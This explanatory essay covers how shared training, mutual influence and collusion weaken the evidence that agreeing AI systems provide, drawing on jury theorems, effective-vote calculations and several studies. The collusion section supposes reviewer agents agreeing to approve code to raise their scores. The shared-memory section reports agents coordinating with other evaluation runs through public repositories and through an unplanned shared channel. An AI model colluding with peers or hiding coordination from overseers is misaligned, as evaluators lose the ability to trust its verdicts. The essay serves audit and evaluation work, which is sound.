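# Collusion and mutual influence among AI systems that communicate, and what their agreement shows

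## Why agreement counts as evidence, and when it stops counting

When several AI systems give the same answer to a question, their agreement is often a reasonable sign that the answer is right. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, and occasionally no evidence at all, if the systems learned from the same material, if one read what another wrote, or if they had some reason to give that answer whether or not it was true.

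Scientists once invented a disease, bixonimania, to test whether AI chatbots would identify it as fake. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described it as "relatively rare", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. A worried patient who checked one chatbot against the other two would have become more confident in a disease that does not exist. The chatbots could all treat the disease as real without consulting each other. Bixonimania had no patients and nobody had discovered it independently, so everything written about it traced back to the people who made it up.

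An agent is an AI model running with its own instructions and context, able to produce answers and often to use tools or send messages. A panel is a group of models or agents that answer the same question so that someone can compare or combine their answers. In a debate, agents read one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own, usually over several rounds. Their first answers are the ones they gave before reading anything from the others.

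Companies now offer panels of AI models as products. In February 2026 the AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council, which runs one question on three models at once. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), a separate model then writes a single answer and marks where the three reached the same conclusion and where they diverged. CIOL gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of the three. Microsoft announced a similar feature for its Copilot research agent in March, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026). Users get one full report from a GPT agent, another from a Claude agent, and a summary of where the two agree. They can then choose between the reports "with higher confidence", according to Microsoft's instructions. Office Watch's *Microsoft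 Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* gives the reasoning behind that promise, which depends heavily on the models' independence. If both models reach the same finding independently, that is "a stronger signal" than one model alone.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a different kind of panel called LLM Council. In his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), several models answer, then review and rank each other's work, and finally a "Chairman" model writes the response. So the chairman works from the models' reactions to one another as well as from their first answers. Many people do something similar by hand. *The Star Chamber*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes a familiar routine of asking Claude, pitting ChatGPT against Claude's response, and pasting the result into Gemini. Gemini's agreement is then no longer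 an independent opinion, because its prompt already includes another model's answer.

### What three matching answers are worth

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly an answer counts as evidence. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and a source is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. It will say "yes" in 70% of the cases where yes is correct and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is how many times more probable that answer is if yes is correct than if it isn't, which here is 70/30, or 7/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio, so a single "yes" moves even odds to 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%.

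If three such sources independently say "yes", their likelihood ratios multiply, and the odds become (7/3)³ = 343/27, about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If the second and third sources copied the first, they would have repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong, so each of their answers has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds then stay at 7 to 3, and the user should be 70% confident in the answer, even though the three "yes" answers look the same as they would from independent sources.

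Real cases will usually fall somewhere between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a classical model with an "opinion leader", whose judgment every other member copies with some probability. Let each of the two followers copy the leader half the time and otherwise judge alone at 70%. When the leader is right, a follower matches with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85; when the leader is wrong, with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. All three are then right together 0.7 × 0.85² = 51% of the time and wrong together 0.3 × 0.65² = 13% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right in about 80% of cases. The same sum for other rates of copying gives:

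| Chance that each follower copies the leader | How often all three agree | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 93% |
| 25% | 49% | 86% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% |
| 75% | 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

In the middle column, copying makes the panel hardly ever disagree, although none of its members got any better at the questions. Someone who notices only how rarely they disagree may well conclude that they are reliable.

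### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet described conditions under which a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge. He considered a group choosing between two alternatives, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

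If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. That rises to 83.7% with five voters and 92% with eleven.

The 78.4% is the chance, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right, while the 93% given earlier is the chance that it is right once all three votes match. If the votes split two to one, the dissenting vote cancels one of the others, the odds fall back to 7 to 3, and the majority is no more credible than a single source. The panel's whole advantage over one source therefore comes from the 37% of questions on which it is unanimous, and hidden copying distorts the estimate most on those same questions.

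Condorcet's other assumptions matter too. If each voter is right only 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 21.6% of the time, which is worse than any one of them. When voters differ in skill, the majority can also be less accurate than the best voter. If one source is right 90% of the time and two others are right 55% of the time, all independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time, so the user would do better to ask only the best source.

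### Independent of what?

Sources that know anything about a subject can't be independent in the everyday sense. Two sources that are each right 70% of the time and never communicate will agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions (49% right together, 9% wrong together), whereas coin flips would agree on 50%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain why with a pair of jurors. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, which makes the other juror more likely to think so too. Their opinions are linked because both depend on the truth, and this kind of link is desirable.

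The calculations above require conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, one source's answer gives no further information about another's. If A is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are two reports of it, conditional independence means that P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and that the same holds with "not A" in place of A. We can multiply likelihood ratios only under this condition.

Keeping sources apart does not guarantee that they are conditionally independent, because they can still share influences. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant on a sunny day. Even if the jurors don't influence one another and the defendant is innocent, one "innocent" vote is evidence of sunshine, which makes the next "innocent" vote more likely. Misleading evidence that every juror has seen links their votes more strongly. Strict conditional independence holds only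 when the truth is the sole common cause of the opinions, which Dietrich and Spiekermann regard as a rather special situation. Perplexity's parallel design stops the three models from reading one another's answers while they work, but it does not remove any influences they already shared.

A shared cause can make agreement much weaker evidence, even when no source copies another. Suppose three quarters of the questions are easy, in that the available evidence points the right way, and each source gets 90% of them right. The remaining quarter are hard, because the evidence misleads, and each source gets only 10% of those right. Each source's overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, as before. Without any copying, all three are right together on 54.7% of questions and wrong together on 18.3%, so a unanimous answer is right about 75% of the time. An observer who knew only the 70% accuracy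 and the absence of communication would have estimated 93%.

More sources of the same kind hardly help. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that in a set-up like this one, as the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the share of easy questions, here 75%, rather than the near-certainty of Condorcet's theorem. Treating easy and hard questions separately doesn't restore the theorem. The sources are independent within each kind, but on hard questions each is more often wrong than right, which violates the assumption of competence, so adding sources makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. For a panel of AI systems, the share of hard questions has to be found by measuring how often the systems miss the same ones.

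### Lewis's witnesses

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, but most questions that people ask AI systems have many, which should make agreement stronger evidence. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for this in 1946. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) opens its discussion of witnesses with the passage, in which Lewis imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same circumstantial story". Each report may be worth little, and the story may be improbable to begin with. But a false witness could have told any of a vast number of false stories, so several witnesses telling the same one by chance is about as likely as drawing the only white marble from a huge lot again and again.

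Agreement among independent witnesses can be strong evidence even when each witness is usually wrong. Suppose a question has 101 possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and each witness is right only 10% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the 100 wrong answers. After one report, the reported answer has a 10% probability of being correct. If a second independent witness gives the same answer, the probability rises to 55%, and a third raises it to 93%. This is because all three witnesses give the correct answer once in 1,000 trials, but the same wrong answer only once in about 13,700. Three agreeing sources that are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question would also give a probability of about 93%.

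However, the argument depends on errors being spread evenly. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, conclude that the strong link Lewis wanted between agreement and probability depends on a principle of indifference, the rule of treating alternatives as equally probable when nothing favours any of them. There is good reason to doubt that AI models' wrong answers are spread this way. Mezha's *AI has a favorite number, and it's not 42* reports that ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 all answered 27 when asked to guess a random number between 1 and 50. If the four had picked at random, the chance of the other three matching the first would have been 1 in 125,000. There was no right answer for them to converge on, and the article attributes the match to patterns in the training data.

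If the example with 101 answers includes a favourite of that kind, each witness is still right one time in ten, but half of all errors fall on a single tempting wrong answer. All three witnesses will give that wrong answer about 9% of the time and the right answer 0.1% of the time, so when all three agree, they are right roughly once in ninety. The witnesses are as accurate as before and have not spoken to one another, but their agreement has changed from strong evidence for an answer to strong evidence against it.

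Lewis also held that agreement counts as evidence only if each witness has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report deserves any belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a proof, by Michael Huemer and then more generally by Erik Olsson, that supports Lewis. The proof can be stated in likelihood ratios. A report that gives a claim no support on its own is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is 1. Under conditional independence the ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is also 1, however many such reports agree.

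Not everyone accepts that the proof settles the question. Huemer later decided that both of its conditions poorly captured the ordinary ideas behind them. Poston uses a different formal model, which scores how well hypotheses explain the reports instead of computing probabilities. It favours truth-telling when there are several witnesses but is neutral when there is only one. That may be a fair account of how people reason about surprising agreement, but the proof still holds for someone who wants a probability for a panel's answer and is willing to assume conditional independence. If three models have no information about what two strangers said in a private conversation last night, the fact that they give the same account of it is no reason to believe it.

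### Common origin, influence and collusion

Independence can fail in three ways that call for different checks.

Common origin covers everything the systems shared before they were asked the question: training data, training methods, an ancestor model, the habit of consulting the same web pages. Bixonimania and the number 27 are both examples. Common origin can produce agreement without any messages between the systems, so a perfect record of their communications would show nothing wrong. The useful check is to test the systems separately on questions with known answers and see whether they make the same mistakes.

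Influence means that one system's output reached another before it answered. The channel may be a debate, a pasted reply, a shared document, or a web page that one model wrote and another later read. To check for influence, an investigator can find out which systems could have read each other's output, then compare their answers with those from a run without the message. Influence can be useful. If one agent finds an error in a calculation and shows it to the others, they should change their answers, and the new consensus may be much better founded than the first answers were. But that consensus rests on one discovery and shouldn't be counted as several independent ones. Experiments can test whether debate improves answers in practice or mostly makes them more alike.

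Collusion is coordination that serves the agents' own or assigned goal at the expense of the purpose they were jointly set to serve. For example, one agent might write code and two others review it, with all three scoring well if the code passes. If the reviewers merely copy an answer, their agreement is still worth as much as the answer they copied. But if the agents settled on "approve" to raise their scores, their agreement is no evidence that the code is good, since they would have approved bad code too. Even a modest suspicion of collusion matters. Suppose the three sources from the earlier example, each right 70% of the time, all say "yes", and there is a one in ten chance that they had agreed to do so in advance. The probability of unanimity is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.343 = 41% if "yes" is correct and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 12% if it isn't, so the probability that "yes" is correct drops from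 93% to 77%.

Test questions may miss collusion, because agents that coordinate only where they have something to gain can look independent on everything else. An evaluator has to ask what the agents stood to gain from the answer they agreed on and what information they could have exchanged, and then test them on cases where the suspected goal favors an answer other than the correct one.

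## Tracing which systems could have read one another

Before asking whether one system influenced another, it helps to check whether it could have, which an investigator can do by drawing a graph. The graph has a point for each answer and for each thing an agent might have read before answering, such as another agent's message, a web page, or a note in shared memory. An arrow runs from one point to another if whoever produced the second could have read the first. Arrows only run forward in time, because an answer can't be influenced by something written after it.

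The investigator then traces each claim back to its source. If an assistant took a claim from an article, the investigator looks for where the article's author got it. The search may end at a measurement, an eyewitness or an original document, or at a page or model whose own source nobody can find. These endpoints are the origins of the answer. The agreement contains at most as many independent pieces of evidence as there are origins, and perhaps fewer, because two origins that look separate may share a source further back.

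Suppose six assistants give the same date for the opening of a bridge:

| Assistant | What it read before answering | Where the date came from |
|---|---|---|
| A | An AI-written article | The article |
| B | The same article | The article |
| C | The same article | The article |
| D | C's answer | The article, through C |
| E | Nothing (answered from memory) | Its training data |
| F | Nothing (answered from memory) | Its training data |

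The six voices have at most three origins: the article, whatever E learned from, and whatever F learned from. If E and F learned the date from the same text, there are two. If the model that wrote the article also learned it from that text, there is only one. If the question is yes-or-no and each origin is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples, a unanimous answer is 99.4% likely to be correct with six independent origins, 93% with three, 84% with two, and 70% with one.

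D may have known the date already, and so may A, B and C. But they would probably have given the same date even if they hadn't known it before reading it, so their answers are no evidence that they did. Treating D as an independent source would require asking it again without showing it C's answer.

Not everything an agent reads is an origin. If an assistant opened twenty pages to find a date and only two give it, the other eighteen don't count as origins. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an answer from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. An investigator needs to trace influence to find out which answers depend on each other, and then check support to find out whether the origin was reliable.

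### Debates, chairs and shared workspaces

The graph for a debate is easy to draw, because the organiser decides who reads whom. Each agent needs a separate point for each round. If five agents all read one another's first answers, every second-round answer has arrows from all five. Five matching answers at the end then have at most five origins, and possibly only one, if four agents switched to the fifth one's answer. Further rounds add no new origins unless an agent looks something up between rounds. A useful transcript therefore includes the first answers, any searches between rounds and the final positions.

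A chair or summarising model has arrows from everything it reads, so its answer shouldn't count as an extra vote. Its summary may also make it harder to recognise where a claim came from. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested this with claims that a fact-checking dataset has too little evidence to support or refute. They passed each claim along a chain of five small models from different developers. Each model saw only the previous one's text and had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received anything to verify the claim with. After the first model, 94% of the outputs still meant the same as the original claim. After the fifth, only 31% did, while 29% had added something to the claim and 21% contradicted it.

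A reader comparing the first text with the last could easily take them for independent accounts, and in a fifth of cases for conflicting ones. Comparing wording can reveal copying but can't rule it out.

In a second version, each model also received a record of the claim's source, its evidence, whether that evidence supported it, and which stages it had already passed through. This time 96% of the final outputs kept the original meaning. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately, so it's unclear which were responsible for this result. The models didn't always pass the record on intact. At the fourth stage, a Mistral model returned it complete only 65% of the time. Having the software that runs the agents keep the record seems safer than relying on the models to copy it.

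Shared memory lets one agent influence another even if they never run at the same time. If one agent writes a note on Monday and another reads it on Friday, someone who looks only at Friday's messages will see no contact between them. If the memory store overwrites notes without keeping earlier versions, it may be impossible to recover what the second agent read.

Forums and code repositories raise the same problem with more authors. An agent reviewing code may see another agent's approval beside it. Any place where one agent can write and another can read belongs on the graph, whatever its intended purpose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts a UK AI Security Institute report that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. It also describes another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents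 found a shared channel that nobody had planned and cited their peers' conduct as a reason for their own. A graph based on the designers' plans would have missed both channels, so an investigator should start from what the agents could reach.

### Reading one another through the web

Agents that can search the web don't need a shared workspace to read one another's output, because one system's output can end up on a page that another retrieves. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited in answering about a thousand questions. It classified 39% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026, and 43% in June. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page may draw on excellent human sources. Still, if these figures are roughly right, an assistant that looks something up is often reading another AI system's work.

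Druck and Smith also simulated what happens when a model retrieves its own writing. They asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best Twitch streamers were, giving it the same six web pages each time, and got ten different answers. Then they had the model expand one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the six pages with that article, and asked again. By the fifth round, all ten answers named the same streamers. One streamer who had appeared in half of the original answers now appeared in all ten. Across 101 questions of this type, replacing one page raised the share of questions for which all ten answers gave identical lists from 3% to 23%. In control runs without self-written pages, the answers did not converge.

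A user who asked the question in ten separate chats would have seen an apparent consensus form, mostly because the model was rereading its own earlier guess. This result comes from a simulation by a company that advises businesses on their visibility in AI search, and Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* cautions that it doesn't prove real AI search is collapsing. In the streamer example, the model always received the article it had written, whereas a real search engine might never return it. But in a more realistic version, where such articles had to compete with the original pages for retrieval, 77% of the questions still ended with identical lists.

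Checking only whether answers are correct may not reveal that they share origins. In the experiments in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), AI-generated pages made up 67% of the available pool and over 80% of what the search returned. The answers had fewer separate origins, but their accuracy stayed stable.

### Grokipedia

The best-documented case of one AI system's writing reaching many others is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok writes the articles. In January 2026 the Guardian tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that it cited Grokipedia nine times in answering just over a dozen questions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers* says the citations appeared on obscure subjects, such as Iran's Basij paramilitary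 force, and not on heavily scrutinised ones like the attack on the US Capitol. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* reports that the model also cited it when asked about the British historian Richard Evans. Users will have the most trouble finding a second source on obscure subjects like these.

Other assistants cite Grokipedia too. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reproduces reporting by The Verge that names Google's Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode, along with Perplexity and Microsoft. The Verge's figures come from Ahrefs, a marketing-data company. Across 13.6 million prompts, Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses, or about 2%, and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million, or about 21%. Law's *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (March 2026) reports that Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia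 and 24.9 million of Wikipedia across several assistants, a ratio of 1 to 70. By early April Grokipedia's visibility in AI search had dropped heavily, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026).

So Grokipedia can't explain much of the agreement among AI systems in general. But for any particular answer, whether these assistants read the same page matters more than Grokipedia's overall share.

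When one assistant cites Grokipedia and another cites Wikipedia, their information often has a single origin. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly every Grokipedia article at launch with its Wikipedia counterpart and found that 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Some others had copied Wikipedia without a notice. For example, both encyclopedias' articles on an Indian power station contain the phrase "Commissioned on 1996". This shared error is better evidence of copying than shared facts are, because two careful authors would agree on the facts anyway. Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites, so following the footnotes would almost never reveal the connection. Other articles, especially on controversial topics, differ considerably from Wikipedia's, and each has to be checked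 individually.

Grokipedia also cites Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with the chatbot that users had shared publicly. One user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grokipedia cited the reply in its article on him. If a reader asked Grok about Verhofstadt and then turned to Grokipedia for confirmation, both accounts could come from Grok.

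Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis", after a joke in the webcomic xkcd about a loop that people had already created without AI. Someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a hurried journalist repeats it, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as proof. The general term is circular reporting. Intelligence agencies also have to watch for it, since three agencies may pass on a story from the same informant, each believing that the other two have confirmed it. The human and AI versions look alike on the graph. If each version of a page has its own point, the loop disappears and every arrow leads back to the first unsourced claim.

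The loop is easier to break among people, because an investigator can ask the journalist where the claim came from, and other Wikipedia editors can challenge the citation in public. On Grokipedia, readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides on them. An analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, presented in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok was also making more than three quarters of the suggestions. It accepted two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it didn't noticeably favor its own. But Grok's approval of its own suggestions is a poor substitute for a second opinion, because the same model may well make the same mistake twice.

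### What to log, and what stays hidden

To draw the graph after the fact, an investigator needs a timestamped record of everything each agent received before it answered. This includes the full prompt with any pasted text, all search results (not only those the agent cited), messages from other agents, files the agent opened, and reads and writes to shared memory. Web pages change, so the log should keep the text as the agent saw it.

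Some of these records deserve more trust than others. Wang and colleagues rank links by how they were established. The software running an agent can log directly that the agent opened a page, a person or another model can infer afterwards that the page affected the answer, or the agent can declare its own sources. Declared sources are the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. The reasoning a model writes out before answering is weak evidence for the same reason, so an assistant's statement that it checked the date independently doesn't justify erasing an arrow. Even a direct log only establishes that an agent read a message, not that the message changed its answer.

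Logs can also change later. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) could find no Grokipedia article that had changed since 24 April. They also found that the site's edit log now listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had broken the links between edits and text. Nine of ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. An investigator who trusted that log would conclude that those edits never influenced the article. Protection against such changes is rare. Wang and colleagues found no mention of it in the descriptions of agent-logging systems they reviewed. Anyone auditing a panel that somebody else operates should save a copy of the log early.

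Training leaves no such record. As Druck and Smith point out, a model answering without search can't attribute its answer to a particular document in its training set. If E and F learned the bridge's date from the same text, no log of their conversations will reveal that shared source. Users can also carry information between systems. Someone who has read C's answer might ask E, "Didn't the bridge open in 1932?" The log will contain the question but won't show where the user got the date.

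A missing arrow is therefore weaker evidence than a recorded one, and the count for the bridge should stay at "between one and three". Comparing the mistakes that E and F make on other questions could help narrow that range, but looking for a newspaper from the week the bridge opened may be quicker.

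## Measuring how far the systems err together before they speak

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same moment to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch in the code repository with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes this to the tendency of agents with the same model, instructions and surroundings to make the same choice. That is a simpler explanation than copying, which an investigator might well suspect on learning that the agents shared a repository.

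Before looking for influence, an investigator needs a baseline for how often the systems agree, and how often they are wrong together, when none has read anything from the others. Suppose five agents discuss a set of questions and all end with the same incorrect answer on 20% of them. If their first answers were already unanimous and wrong on 18%, the discussion made little difference. If that figure was 3%, most of the unanimous errors arose during the discussion. Someone who has only the final answers can't tell these cases apart, and may blame the discussion for the effects of shared training.

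### From a table of mistakes to a correlation

The measurement starts with a few hundred questions that have known answers and resemble the one at issue. The evaluator asks each system every question in a fresh session, so that no system sees another's answer. The evaluator then records each answer and whether it was right in a table with a row for each question and a column for each system.

Take two systems that each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. Comparing their columns might give:

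| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 58 | 12 |
| A wrong | 12 | 18 |

If the errors were independent, both systems would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the questions, but here they are both wrong on 18%. The error correlation, written ρ, puts this excess on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the systems are always right and wrong together. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, then

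ρ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

which in this case is (0.18 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.43. With more than two systems, the evaluator calculates ρ for every pair and takes the average.

Counting how often the systems agree can't replace measuring the correlation between their errors, because agreement also depends on accuracy. These two are right or wrong together on 76% of questions, while two independent systems that are each 90% accurate would be right or wrong together on 82%. Errors can also be highly correlated without any contact between the systems. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the sources never communicated, but the correlation was 0.57.

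### Effective votes

A formula converts the correlation into an effective number of votes, the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. The survey statistician Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s to calculate how much information a survey loses by interviewing people in clusters.

To derive it, score each of n systems 1 if it is wrong on a question and 0 if it is right. If each is wrong with probability p, each score has variance v = p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances plus a covariance of ρv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

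Var(mean) = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent systems the variance of the mean would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging cancels errors that the systems make independently, but not errors they share. As n grows, the variance of the mean therefore falls towards ρv rather than zero, and n_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

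| Error correlation | 3 systems | 9 systems | 30 systems | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, reports an extreme case. The errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models together worth 1.03 independent votes.

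The formula assumes that the systems are about equally accurate and the pairs about equally correlated. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses n_eff independent voters only as an approximation of a correlated panel, and a correlation alone does not give the probability that a particular verdict is right. The figure also covers only the systems' first answers, and discussion can lower it further.

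### Nine judges, two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, from seven families (groups of related models from one developer). In the main dataset, each model judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

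On the main dataset, the judges were individually wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The mean correlation of their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding more judges with the same mean correlation could raise the total to at most about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

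The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, allowing for differences in item difficulty. Their majority was right on about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. On the other two datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, although someone without an answer key wouldn't have known which judge to pick.

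The judges' agreement was still informative. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time. On the rest, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Learning that the panel was unanimous would therefore raise the odds that its verdict was right from about 2.6:1 to 10:1. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

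Kohli tried several more complex ways of combining the votes than a plain majority. One estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and another gives more weight to judges that did well on items with known answers. The best stable result on any dataset closed 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which set the weights from the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. No weighting could have corrected the 51 items that every judge got wrong. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

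Human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Kohli didn't follow individual people from item to item. For each item, the simulated human panels use ten labels drawn at random from everyone's labels, which removes the effect of any habits that particular people share. The "correct" label also comes from the same crowd.

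Adding many more models didn't help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three datasets and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They point out that the count depends on what the panel is for. If the aim is to reproduce how human opinion divides on each item, the same 32 models are worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels.

### Why a similar panel beat all its members

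Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *SynthAVE*. Their judges read product descriptions and decided whether the text supported a stated attribute (such as the colour silver), contradicted it, or left it open. Seven model families with three prompts each made 21 judge configurations, which assessed 12,726 products. The configurations' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36 (0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families), so the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet their majority vote was right on 95% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

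Both results can hold because the effective number of votes doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Consider two panels of three systems. In both, each system is wrong on 30% of questions and each pair is wrong together on 15%, so the correlation is 0.29 and the panel is worth 1.9 votes:

| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 40% | 55% |
| Only one wrong | 45% | 0% |
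| Exactly two wrong | 0% | 45% |
| All three wrong | 15% | 0% |
| Majority right | 85% | 55% |

A majority vote among three systems corrects a mistake that only one of them makes, but adopts a mistake that two share. Real panels also differ in how often their mistakes are shared. Kohli's judges were wrong on 32% of items on average, and taking a majority removed only about a seventh of that error. The Amazon judges were wrong on 12%, and taking a majority removed more than half. A larger share of the Amazon judges' mistakes must have been made by only a minority of the panel, probably because a product description usually settles the question, whereas many of Kohli's items divide human readers too.

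The answer key may also have inflated the Amazon panel's score. For 89% of products, the majority vote matched the data generator's intended label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 3% wrong. Weighted across the whole dataset, the panel got credit for a wrong answer on about 2% of products, so its true accuracy is closer to 93%. Correcting the key would also change the single judges' scores, but it could only narrow the panel's lead or leave it the same, because the panel would lose credit on every one of those products and a single judge might not.

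The expert found no mistakes in the 100 unanimous verdicts in that sample. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be around 3%, well below the 9% in Kohli's experiment. So an evaluator deciding how far to trust a panel's unanimous verdicts should measure how often they are right on similar questions, as well as calculating the panel's effective votes.

### Which systems make the same mistakes

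Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied what predicts shared mistakes in more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Two models that do this seem to confirm each other, whereas different wrong answers would show up as disagreement. On the HELM leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

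When both models erred, pairs from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on a second leaderboard. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the second leaderboard. For two HELM models from different developers, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts a 60% match if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones more alike.

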